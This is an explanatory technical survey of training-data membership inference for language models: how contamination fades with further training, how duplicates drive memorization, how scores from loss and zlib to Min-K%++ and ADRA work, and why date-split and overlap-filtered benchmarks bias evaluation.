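Bordt and colleagues tested whether benchmark questions in the training data still raise a model's score at the end of training. They trained a 124-million-parameter model and measured its data in multiples of the amount recommended by the Chinchilla scaling law, which is 20 tokens per parameter, or about 2.5 billion tokens for this model. Between the first and second multiples, the model saw some questions up to 144 times. After one more multiple, it still did better on those questions than on ones it had never seen. After five more, the difference in accuracy had disappeared, even for questions it had seen 144 times.

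They found similar forgetting in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Inserting four copies of each question into its training raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, but the model lost 87% of that gain over the next 25,000 steps, or 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the small-model experiment and again found that the model forgot the questions, although the initial differences in loss were smaller.

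Accuracy is a coarse measure of what a model retains, because a multiple-choice answer changes only when one option overtakes another. The gain in accuracy can vanish while the model's probabilities still show some effect of the exposure. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that OLMo's probabilities still reflected the order of the training data in its first epoch after 544 billion more tokens of training, though they needed 64 million tokens of text to establish this.

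The later training also has to contain new text for the difference in loss to disappear. When Bordt and colleagues instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, the difference stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Copies of questions had a stronger effect when they were spread evenly over the run than when they were concentrated near the beginning or the end.

### Copies and epochs

Two epochs and two copies in one epoch both expose the model to a document twice, but the effects differ. In the averaging example, a second pass through the whole dataset leaves the average unchanged, while a second copy of one item doubles that item's separation. A neural network does change during a second epoch, because training keeps reducing its loss on the same texts, but an extra copy still gives one document an advantage over the rest.

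Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how duplicate copies and additional epochs affect verbatim recitation. They generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each training sequence appeared in it. The models generated sequences with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as sequences with one. At that rate, doubling the number of copies increases recitation about eightfold. Doubling the number of epochs only about tripled it, regardless of the number of copies.

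They then tried to tell the recited sequences from new text that the same model had generated. Their three membership scores had AUCs close to 0.5 for sequences with a single copy and up to 0.90 for heavily duplicated ones. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best score identified 10% of the single-copy sequences, a hundred times the rate expected by chance. That figure probably overstates how well the method detects single-copy sequences in general, because the model had already produced these ones unprompted, so they were likely among the best memorized.

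Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginning of a training sequence and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each doubling of the number of copies in the training data, from 2 to 900, raised the share of sequences the models could complete by about the same number of percentage points. Heavily duplicated text is often boilerplate that any model might guess, so they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) confirmed for models with 3 billion parameters that recitation takes more than a few repeats, and that each further repeat adds less.

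Recitation can stay rare while the loss falls steadily. *How2Everything* (2026) reports the loss more directly, for the two sizes of Olmo 3. During 10 billion tokens of mid-training, a shorter stage after pretraining that uses selected data and a falling learning rate, the models saw some documents once and others up to ten times. The paper gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and the table converts it back to loss.

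| Exposures | Perplexity, 7B model | Loss, 7B model | Perplexity, 32B model | Loss, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 2.34 | 8.0 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 2.14 | 6.0 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 1.81 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 1.2 | 0.18 |

Each exposure, through the tenth, lowered the smaller model's loss by about 0.2 nats per token. Each lowered the larger model's loss by about 0.3 until little loss remained. Banaei and colleagues also found that the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, but their effect per exposure was only about a tenth as large. Their 1-billion-parameter model was smaller, and their mid-training run was five times as long, which left more time for forgetting. The groups in *How2Everything* also contained different documents, so the gap between zero exposures and one may partly reflect differences in how hard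 the documents were to predict.

### Whether a page is really read once

Removing duplicate documents doesn't remove duplicate passages. If two news sites print the same press release, a filter that compares whole pages will keep both because the rest of each page differs. Kandpal and colleagues examined two web corpora, C4 and OpenWebText, that had already been deduplicated by document. Each still contained millions of 400-character sequences that occurred ten or more times, and a few occurred tens of thousands of times. When repeated passages were also removed from C4, a model trained on it reproduced about 20 times less of its training text.

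Models that researchers use as examples of one-epoch training were often trained for longer. The Pythia models trained on deduplicated data finished their first epoch at about step 99,000 and continued to step 143,000, nearly one and a half epochs. Duan and colleagues therefore used the checkpoint from the end of the first epoch. The original OLMo models also continued into a second epoch.

Developers also repeat the sources they value most, as the Olmo 3 team did. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) argues that the one-epoch rule suits huge web corpora but may not apply to carefully selected text. It cites Microsoft's Phi-4, whose developers reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data (text written by other models). Mid-training can add another exposure. For example, some Wikipedia pages were in both the pretraining and mid-training data for OLMo 2.

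As new text runs short, pretraining increasingly repeats data, according to Chai and Xiong. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) goes further and expects developers to revisit a fixed corpus for many epochs. Its own experiments used only 75 million tokens, however, so they aren't evidence of what large developers do now. Experiments on how much repetition is useful point in two directions:

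- *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) trained models for 100 epochs on between 0.2 and 2 billion tokens, and found that larger datasets could go through more epochs before the benefit levelled off.
- Chai and Xiong found that, with the dataset held fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

For a large model on a large corpus, a few passes therefore seems more plausible than dozens, but developers of closed models rarely publish how many they used. Chai and Xiong also found that repeating one block of data several times before moving to the next made the model worse at predicting new text. A developer who follows their advice will spread the repeats across the training run, and copies spread this way left the strongest effect in Bordt and colleagues' experiments.

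More exposures make detection easier. The test with an AUC of 0.68 catches 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If each exposure added equally to the separation, as in the averaging example, the test would catch 16% with two exposures and 62% with four. Real gains are smaller because, as Banaei and colleagues found, scores also vary more between documents as the number of copies grows. Developers tend to repeat encyclopedias and scientific papers in training, so the publishers of these texts have a better chance of detecting them than the owner of an ordinary web page has of detecting theirs.

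Copies also make a positive result harder to interpret. If the same paragraph appears on forty websites, a high score may be good evidence that the model trained on that wording, but it doesn't show which of the forty pages the developer used. A low score is ambiguous too, because a page the model saw once, early in training, may score no higher than one it never saw.

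## Telling a remembered passage from an easy one

A passage can have a low loss because the model trained on it, or simply because it is easy to predict. A text's difficulty is how improbable a language model finds it, regardless of whether the model trained on it. Difficulty varies between texts by far more than one exposure can lower the loss. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) started from a GPT-2 model with a perplexity of 56.8 on news summaries and 200.3 on tweets, equivalent to losses of 4.04 and 5.30 nats per token. The gap of 1.26 is more than fifty times the average advantage of 0.022 that Banaei and colleagues measured.

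Sorting texts by loss to find training data therefore turns up a lot of easy text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes applying this method to 200,000 samples generated by the largest GPT-2. The most probable samples included memorized text, such as the MIT software licence, but also repetitive passages that GPT-2 found likely but had not memorized. Sorting by loss can also miss training data. Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* that a training text that mixes several languages can have a high loss.

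### How good a correction has to be

The usual remedy is to estimate how difficult the passage is and subtract that from its loss. As Mattern and colleagues write the rule, the tester flags a passage x as a member if

L(x) − d(x) < γ

where L(x) is the loss, d(x) is the estimated difficulty and γ is a threshold. Many of the scores that researchers have proposed differ mainly in what they use for d(x).

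The estimate has to be extremely accurate. Suppose that losses vary between passages with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, and that one exposure lowers the loss by 0.02. If the estimate has a correlation of ρ with the loss, subtracting the best multiple of it shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of √(1 − ρ²). The bell-curve formula for the AUC then gives:

| Correlation of estimate with loss | Remaining standard deviation | AUC |
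|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

A correlation of 0.9 barely helps here, though it would be excellent for most purposes. The calculation also assumes that seeing the passage in training changes only the loss and not the estimate, which is untrue of several scores.

### Two invented sentences

This example uses two five-word sentences and counts each word as one token. The model never trained on "She closed the front gate" but trained once on "My heron ate the harmonica", which lowered the loss on each word of that sentence by 0.02 nats. The figures are invented, but each row is consistent with a complete set of next-word probabilities.

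| Word | Probability | Loss | Probability of top prediction | Entropy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 5.20 | 1.83 |
| closed | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.15 | 4.58 | 1.99 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| front | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.86 |
| gate | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.58 |
| My | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.10 | 5.20 | 1.83 |
| heron | 0.0005 | 7.60 | 0.04 | 5.77 | 1.69 |
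| ate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.20 | 4.47 | 2.12 |
| the | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 3.54 | 2.41 |
| harmonica | 0.0005 | 7.60 | 0.10 | 6.13 | 1.87 |

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty before it sees the next word. It is the average loss the model would have if that word were drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. The spread is the standard deviation of the loss under the same draw. After "She closed the front", for example, the model puts 90% of its probability on one word, presumably "door", so its entropy is low.

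The average loss is 2.72 for the gate sentence and 4.98 for the heron sentence. A loss threshold would therefore pick the gate sentence, which was not in the training data. The heron sentence was in the training data, but without that one exposure its loss would have been 5.00, just 0.02 higher.

### Repetition and rare words

The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the passage after compression with zlib, a common file-compression program:

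L(x) / zlib(x)

Dividing a passage's loss by its zlib-compressed size requires only the loss from the model, but it assumes that text which compresses well is also easy for a language model. This works for repetition, because zlib saves space by finding repeated strings. But zlib doesn't model grammar or meaning, so the compressed size doesn't reflect that "door" is a likely word after "front". The two sentences compress to 31 and 34 bytes, and dividing by such similar numbers leaves their order unchanged. The score also depends on length, because the loss is an average over tokens while the compressed size is a total. A passage twice as long scores roughly half as much, so testers should compare only passages of similar length.

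Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, took a different approach and ignored the easy words. Their Min-K% score averages the log-probabilities of the least likely k% of tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) Σ log p(xₜ), over the set S of the least likely k% of tokens

Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the k% of tokens in a text that the model rates least likely. It assumes that an unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probability, and that a text from the training data contains fewer. "Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" tests values of k from 10 to 50 and settles on 20, which leaves only the least likely word in a five-word sentence. Min-K% removes the noise from words that any model would predict, and it requires only the probability of each token. However, it doesn't distinguish a word that is improbable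 because the text is unseen from one that is improbable because it is rare. In the example, the lowest score is −3.91 in the non-member ("closed") and −7.60 in the member ("heron"), so the non-member still looks more like a member.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, illustrate this failure with an example of their own, in which Min-K% gives −0.88 to a non-member made of common words and −2.94 to a member with words like "erudite" and "conundrum". Their score, DC-PDD, brings in how common each word is:

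αₜ = −p(xₜ) · log f(xₜ)

Here p is the model's probability for the token and f is the token's frequency in a public corpus. The score averages α over the first occurrence of each token, since a word is easier to predict once it has appeared. DC-PDD is based on the assumption that a confident prediction of a rare word is better evidence that the passage was in the training data than a confident prediction of a common one.

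This correction can be weak. If "heron" makes up one word in a million and "the" one in twenty, their weights are 13.8 and 3.0, a ratio of less than five. But the model gives "the" 600 times the probability of "heron" in the same sentence, so common words still dominate the average. A cap on α limits this. On two of the study's three benchmarks, the cap was 0.01, so all words with a probability above roughly 0.3% count the same. DC-PDD then becomes close to a count of the words to which the model didn't assign a very low probability. DC-PDD can't correct for how well a word fits its context, because f is the same in every context. The tester needs token probabilities and a corpus that resembles the training data, for which the study used about 15 gigabytes of web text.

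### Altered copies and unrelated prefixes

The neighbour score of Mattern and colleagues estimates difficulty from slightly altered copies of the passage. With n copies x̃ᵢ, it is

L(x) − (1/n) Σ L(x̃ᵢ)

They made as many as 100 copies of each text and replaced one word in each copy with a word proposed by BERT, another language model. Hiding the original word from BERT completely could have led it to replace "great" with "bad", so they hid it only partly. The tester needs only losses from the model being tested, but has to query that model once for every copy.

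The copies share the passage's topic, style, length and rare names, so subtracting their average loss removes most of the effect of the passage's difficulty. The score still includes the difference in predictability between the author's words and the ones BERT put in their place. If "opened" has a probability of 0.05 after "She", the copy "She opened the front gate" has a loss 0.18 nats per word lower than the original, assuming the later words keep their probabilities. That difference is nine times the effect of exposure. In a 500-word passage, the same swap would change the loss per word by a hundredth as much, but the score would still depend on whether authors tend to choose more or less predictable words than BERT does.

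The subtraction also removes most of the evidence of training. A copy of the heron sentence with "stork" in place of "heron" still has four words that the model trained on, so the copy gets most of the benefit of that exposure. If those four words keep their full advantage, only 0.004 of the 0.02 nats remains in the difference.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCaLL*, put unrelated text in front of the passage instead of altering it. They measured the average log-likelihood LL with and without a prefix P made of known non-members:

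ReCaLL(x) = LL(x | P) / LL(x)

Both log-likelihoods are negative, so their ratio equals the loss with the prefix divided by the loss without it. The prefix was expected to disturb the model's predictions more for a memorized text than for an unseen one, which would give members a higher ratio.

Dividing by the original loss compares each passage with itself, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty. Suppose the prefix raises the loss of both sentences by 0.10 nats per word and also cancels the heron sentence's 0.02 advantage. The ratio is then 1.037 for the gate sentence and 1.024 for the heron sentence, because the 0.10 increase is a larger share of the gate sentence's smaller loss.

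ReCaLL requires token probabilities and some texts known to be non-members. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) questions both the need for known non-members and the assumption that they all work equally well as prefixes. Xie and colleagues themselves found that prefixes resembling the tested passage worked better than dissimilar ones. This suggests that the score could mislead when the prefix comes from the same source and period as the non-members being tested. The prefix may then help the model predict them simply because they are alike, which lowers their ratio and makes the members stand out.

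### The model's own uncertainty

The model's own probabilities offer another estimate of difficulty, because they show how predictable the next word was at each point. Zhang, Sun and colleagues start from the idea that training tends to make a text a local maximum of the model's distribution, more probable than versions with one token changed. Their Min-K%++ score compares each token's log-probability with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the log-probabilities the model expected at that position:

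zₜ = (log p(xₜ) − μₜ) / σₜ

It then averages the lowest k% of these values. The mean μ is the negative entropy, so z is the entropy minus the loss, divided by the spread. With this score, "heron" is much weaker evidence that the passage was not in the training data. Its loss is 7.60 at a position where the entropy is 5.77, which gives a z of −1.08. The word "gate" has a lower loss, but the model put almost all the probability at that position on a different word, and its z is −1.52.

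*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* subtracts entropy without dividing by the spread. The score, called ETD, is the average of

ℓₜ − λhₜ

over the first occurrence of each token, where ℓ is the loss, h the entropy and λ a constant. The name "free energy" comes from a formula in physics with the same shape. There is a good reason to expect the subtraction to help: if the model's probabilities were exactly right, the loss on new text would equal the entropy on average, whether the text was easy or hard.

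The paper's mathematical argument is less reassuring. It proves that a suitable λ reduces the noise if loss and entropy rise and fall together, and that the average gap between members and non-members survives if the two groups have the same average entropy. But training on a passage can also make the model more certain about it, and in the paper's own illustration, members move towards lower loss and lower entropy as exposure increases. If one exposure lowers the loss by 0.02 and the entropy by 0.01, then with λ = 1 the correction removes half of the signal. The paper finds that the correction can still help in this case, but under stricter conditions. It also proves a minimum size for the gap, but that minimum shrinks in proportion to the number of documents, and the proof then subtracts an allowance for how far the model is from fitting its training data as well as it could. For a model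 that reads billions of documents about once, the result is probably below zero, so it doesn't guarantee any gap.

*Gap-K%* measures how far each token falls short of the model's favourite:

gₜ = (log p(xₜ) − log pₘₐₓ) / σₜ

where pₘₐₓ is the probability of the top prediction. The score smooths g over neighbouring tokens, because memorized text tends to come in continuous stretches, and averages the lowest k%. The argument for it comes from the gradient. When the model trains on "gate" after "front", the strongest push against any wrong answer falls on the one with the highest probability, here "door". Members should therefore have fewer positions where the model confidently expected something else. Min-K%++ can give the same value to a word that the model missed because it had no idea and to one it missed because it was sure of another, and the gap separates these cases.

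The gradient argument shows which way training shifts the probabilities, but not by how much. After one exposure, the model still gives "door" a much higher probability than "gate". Writers also often choose unexpected words, so the gap could come from an unusual choice or from an unseen text. All three scores require the model's full list of probabilities at each position, which many programming interfaces don't provide.

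The table uses k = 20 for Min-K% and its relatives, sets λ to 1 and omits the smoothing in Gap-K%. The neighbour score uses only the copies with "opened" and "stork", and "stork" has a probability of 0.001. The last column removes the heron sentence's 0.02 advantage and changes nothing else.

| Score | Members should be | Gate sentence (non-member) | Heron sentence (member) | Heron sentence, never trained on |
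|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | lower | 2.72 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| zlib | lower | 0.088 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Min-K% | higher | −3.91 | −7.60 | −7.62 |
| Neighbours | lower | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ReCaLL | higher | 1.037 | 1.024 | 1.020 |
| Min-K%++ | higher | −1.52 | −1.08 | −1.09 |
| ETD | lower | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Gap-K% | higher | −1.83 | −2.83 | −2.84 |

Only the neighbour score and Min-K%++ put the sentences in the right order, and both would have even if the model had never trained on the heron sentence. The neighbour score and ETD come closest to removing the effect of difficulty, cutting the difference between the sentences from 2.27 nats per word to about 0.04, which is still twice the effect of the exposure. Longer passages reduce chance differences like these, but not a consistent difference in style.

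### Where in the passage to look

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PDR*, argue that the start of a passage carries the best evidence. With little context to go on, the model is uncertain there, so a confident prediction suggests memory. Later, the context makes the next word easier for members and non-members alike. PDR multiplies each token's log-probability by a weight that falls with its position t in a passage of T tokens, for example

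w(t) = 1 − α(t − 1)/(T − 1)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how steeply the weight falls. The weights can be added to most existing scores, which then need no more access than before. With Min-K%, PDR first selects the least likely tokens and then weights them.

This reduces noise from the end of the passage but makes the score more sensitive to how the passage begins. A stock opening looks like evidence of training, and a non-member whose strangest words come late is more likely to be mistaken for a member. With α = 1, "harmonica" has no effect on the score. If the tester uses an excerpt from the middle of a document, the model may have seen the excerpt's opening words during training with pages of context before them, so they weren't necessarily hard to predict then.

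The method of Chang and colleagues, CAMIA, follows the loss along the whole passage and combines several signals:

- The slope of a straight line fitted to the token losses, since they expect the loss to fall faster as a member becomes familiar.
- The share of tokens with a loss below a threshold. One switch from English to Bulgarian can dominate an average, but it hardly affects a count.
- How irregularly the loss jumps from token to token, which should be less for members.
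- How much the loss falls when the passage appears a second time in the prompt. It should fall less for members, because the model has already learned them.
- The loss divided by token diversity, the number of different tokens as a share of all tokens, which corrects for repetition.

These signals remove different kinds of noise, but none of them is specific to training. Loss also falls steeply on a story that soon settles into a formula, whether or not the model trained on it. In the two example sentences no word appears twice, so dividing by token diversity changes nothing. CAMIA needs token losses and a set of known non-members. It uses the non-members to measure how unusual each signal is, then adds up the results. A second version learns how to weight the signals, which also requires known members, and outsiders rarely have those.

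### Gradients and reconstruction

A tester with the model's weights can measure more than its probabilities. In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attach a small adapter to the model and compute the gradient for the passage, which shows how training on it would change the adapter. They calculate eight numbers from each of the adapter's gradient matrices: two measure the size of the changes, two measure how far the largest changes lie from the middle of the matrix, and four measure how concentrated or uneven the changes are. A small neural network, trained on texts labelled as members or non-members of the training data, turns these numbers into a score, which they call GDS.

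GDS assumes that familiar text produces smaller and more concentrated gradients. The evidence came from training LLaMA-7B on unseen books for seven epochs, far more exposure than a single pass. Gradients contain many more values than the loss, so they could in principle reveal much more, but they also depend on how easy a passage is to predict. The gradient at the model's output is the difference between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so an easy passage produces small gradients even if the model has never seen it.

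The labelled examples add another source of error, because the network can learn any difference between the two groups. GDS had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96 across five models on WikiMIA, a benchmark with Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and from after 2023 as non-members. It reached 0.99 with all five on BookMIA, which also takes its non-members from books published after a cutoff date. But plain perplexity had AUCs of 0.22 to 0.29 on BookMIA with three of those models. This is far below chance, so the supposed members were harder to predict than the non-members. The two groups evidently differ in ways unrelated to training, and GDS may have learned to recognise those differences.

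Another approach tests whether the model can rebuild the passage. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give the model the start of a passage, collect many continuations and measure how much of the real ending appears in them. One of their measures is the share of the ending's words that fall within a long enough run of matching words, so isolated matches on common words don't count. The method works with a chat service that returns only text. It can't distinguish a remembered ending from a formulaic one that any good model would produce, and it will miss most passages that the model saw only once.

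Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, try to bring out weaker traces of memorization by training the model further. Their method, ADRA, uses reinforcement learning. The model generates continuations of a passage, and training makes those that more closely resemble the real ending more likely. They then sample again, expecting better reconstructions of passages that were in the pretraining data.

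This training may also teach the model the endings of non-members. To limit this, ADRA compares each continuation with a pool that contains the real ending and several endings from other passages, and rewards its closest match to any of them. The ADRA+ variant includes the real ending more often for passages that an earlier score, such as Min-K%++, rates as likely members. This can carry over the earlier score's mistakes, because an easy non-member with a high rating gets more training on its own ending. Both versions require the model's weights, a batch of candidate passages and enough computing power to train the model.

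Yin and colleagues tested ADRA+ on the instruction-tuned version of the smaller Olmo 3 model, with arXiv papers from the training corpus as members and later papers as non-members. It had an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.815 for sampling without further training. This test favoured detection, since the average arXiv paper went into the Olmo 3 corpus more than twice. ADRA+ also scored 0.903 on paraphrased versions of the papers, so it was probably responding to their subject matter or date as well as their wording. WikiMIA-2024 Hard pairs old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles, which removes most differences in topic. ADRA+ had an AUC of 0.606 on that benchmark with the model Qwen2-7B.

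## Choosing a fair comparison group

Every AUC compares members with a group of non-members, and changing that group can change the AUC more than changing the score does. With small models, researchers usually split the data at random before training, so the two groups differ only in whether the model saw them. An outsider can't do this for a language model that has already been trained and has to find non-members afterwards.

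Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat this as a problem of cause and effect. Testing a score on non-members collected afterwards is like judging a drug from hospital records instead of a randomized trial, because the patients who took it may have differed from the rest to begin with. Here, training on a text is the treatment and the membership score is the outcome. Each text has two possible scores, Y(1) from a model that trained on it and Y(0) from a model that didn't, and a real model gives only one of them. If E_M is the average over members and E_N the average over non-members, the gap between the two groups is

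E_M[Y(1)] − E_N[Y(0)] = E_M[Y(1) − Y(0)] + (E_M[Y(0)] − E_N[Y(0)])

Only E_M[Y(1) − Y(0)] is the effect of training. The term in round brackets is how much the groups would have differed if the model had trained on neither.

In the earlier example, loss varies between passages with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and one exposure lowers it by 0.02 nats, so well-matched groups give an AUC of 0.51. If the non-members are also 0.30 nats harder to predict, the AUC rises to 0.67, but it would be 0.66 even if training had no effect.

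### Old pages against new ones

The surest way to find a non-member, a text the model did not see in training, is to take one written after the model was trained. Shi and colleagues built the WikiMIA benchmark this way. It uses Wikipedia articles about events, some from before 2017 and some from 2023 onwards, so it suits any model trained in between. The detection method Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 on this benchmark. The labels are reliable, but the two groups are at least six years apart, so the score may partly reflect differences in date rather than membership.

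In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how much the comparison group matters by guessing membership without consulting any model. Their simplest rule for WikiMIA classified a text as a member if the latest date it mentioned was before 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, this rule caught 52.3% of the members, while the best published attack, Min-K%++, caught 43.2%. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, on 80% of the texts. It caught 94.7% of the members in the remaining 20%.

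They did the same for eight benchmarks, including one of captioned images, and beat the best published result on every one. The table covers six of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Guess without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Detection rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv excerpts, before and after a cutoff | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
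| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Detection rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Detection rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Detection rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Narrowing the gap in dates helps but doesn't remove the problem. When the members were all the arXiv papers before March 2023, Das and colleagues could identify a tenth of them, with no false positives, just by checking that a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later. The vocabulary changed even between February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March.

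The success of these classifiers shows that a test could score high on these benchmarks without detecting any trace of training. It doesn't prove that Min-K%++ was responding to dates, because the classifiers, unlike most of the attacks, had the advantage of learning from labelled members and non-members.

Duan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the attacks respond to the change in dates. They kept the model (the largest Pythia) and took the members from the same Wikipedia text, but replaced the held-out articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.680 for the plain loss, from 0.517 to 0.719 for Min-K%, and from 0.579 to 0.796 for a score that subtracts a second model's loss. The model's memory of the members can't have changed, so the improvement came from the new comparison group.

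### How widespread the problem is

In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) counted at least ten new attacks whose evaluation relied on texts collected after the fact. They ran a bag-of-words classifier on the benchmarks they could obtain. It had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, 0.94 on BookMIA, 0.69 on full arXiv papers, and about 0.6 on sets of arXiv abstracts and Stack Exchange posts.

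The classifier often separated the two groups using trivial words. For WikiMIA these were mostly years, and for BookMIA they were fragments of contractions such as "didn" and "wasn", because the two groups of books were formatted differently. Such benchmarks are hard to repair. One used Project Gutenberg books matched by original publication date, between 1850 and 1910, but the classifier still separated them almost perfectly using the standard text that Gutenberg adds to its files. Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book to remove this text, and the AUC was still 0.89. Books that Gutenberg had released more recently contained fewer old spellings and fewer racial slurs.

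Despite earlier warnings, *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it examined. The only one it found mostly unaffected was LAION-MI, a set of captioned images. Yet Das and colleagues had already identified 8.9% of that set's members at a 1% false positive rate without using a model, while the best attack identified 2.5%. LAION-MI's makers had matched the two groups on average, but a few unusual captions, some with stray Russian letters, still showed which group they came from.

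Even and colleagues propose estimators that statistically adjust for measured differences between the groups, and they tested these on pretrained and fine-tuned language models. The adjustment assumes that every kind of text had some chance of being in either group. An article about an event in 2023 could not be in a corpus collected in 2022, so although reweighting can correct for topic or style, it can't separate the effect of training from that of a hard cutoff date.

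A publisher who wants to know whether a model trained on an article from 2015 might set the detection threshold using articles from this year, which cannot have been in the training data. Duan and colleagues found that a threshold chosen this way separates texts by age. It would flag many 2015 articles that the model had never seen.

### Held-out text that the model has partly seen

A random split avoids these differences but brings the opposite problem. The Pile, the corpus behind the Pythia models, came with a held-out portion from the same sources, and its makers had removed documents that duplicated the training data. Duan and colleagues measured how much of the remaining text the models had nevertheless seen. For a text of m words, their overlap measure is

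overlap = (number of n-word sequences that also occur in the training data) / (m − n + 1)

Overlap is measured as a share of all the n-word sequences in a text. A 200-word excerpt, for example, contains 194 seven-word sequences. In held-out Wikipedia text, an average of 32.5% of seven-word sequences also occurred somewhere in the training data, which would be about 63 of the 194. Elsewhere the paper gives 39.3% for Wikipedia, the same figure it gives for arXiv. The average was 62.3% for legal opinions, 72.8% for a set of generated mathematics problems and 76.9% for code from GitHub.

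Quotations, stock phrases, software licences and standard ways of writing a loop contribute to this overlap. A model that has trained on many pieces of a non-member predicts it better. This raises Y(0), so training on the text itself would improve the prediction less. In the extreme case, the corpus contains an exact copy of the supposed non-member, which makes it a member.

When Duan and colleagues kept only the non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, detection improved sharply. Meeus and colleagues later ran their bag-of-words classifier on the filtered texts.

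| Source | Average overlap before filtering | AUC of the loss before filtering | AUC of the loss after filtering | AUC without the model after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.580 |
| arXiv | 39.3% | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.730 |
| PubMed Central | 41.0% | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| GitHub | 76.9% | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.860 |

The rise could mean that overlap had been hiding a real trace, or that the filter had selected unusual texts that any model would predict poorly. For PubMed Central and GitHub, the filter seems to explain most of the rise, since word counts alone separated the groups about as well as the loss did (last column). For Wikipedia, word counts explain only part of the rise. The filter may still explain the rest, because a bag-of-words classifier misses differences in word order and style. Duan and colleagues warned that this filtering makes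 the groups differ and didn't recommend it for benchmarks.

Even a mild filter can bias the comparison if it applies to only one group. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of identical rare documents. If both are in the training portion, removing duplicates leaves one, but if both are in the held-out portion and the filter only checks held-out texts against the training data, both remain. Rare duplicated documents are then more common among the non-members. Removing duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it prevents this, but it must be done before the model is trained.

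### Near-copies

The overlap measure is also sensitive to small edits. Changing every eighth word of a 200-word text leaves only 13% of its seven-word sequences intact, so the text would pass as a clean non-member even though seven in eight of its words are the same.

Duan and colleagues tested how membership scores treat near-copies. They replaced 1, 10 or 25 tokens in each member with random ones, and set thresholds that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members as members. The loss score flagged none of the edited members, even those with one token changed, and the score that uses a second model flagged fewer than 1% of those with one change. When they instead replaced about 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the loss score flagged about 2% and the other score 4% to 8%. So both scores flagged slightly altered training texts less often than texts the model had never seen.

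Part of the reason is that a random token is very improbable. It might add 10 nats to the total loss of a 250-token passage, or 0.04 nats per token, which is twice the assumed effect of one exposure. That is still small compared with the usual differences between passages, so it's surprising that a single change reduced the number of passages flagged by the loss score to zero.

The effect is very different when the altered copies are in the training data and the tester scores the original. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100-token sequences in public-domain books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one epoch. The AUC was 0.59 with a single copy of a sequence and 0.90 with ten exact copies. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens replaced, it was 0.87, and when those nine each had about a third of their tokens replaced, it was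 0.68.

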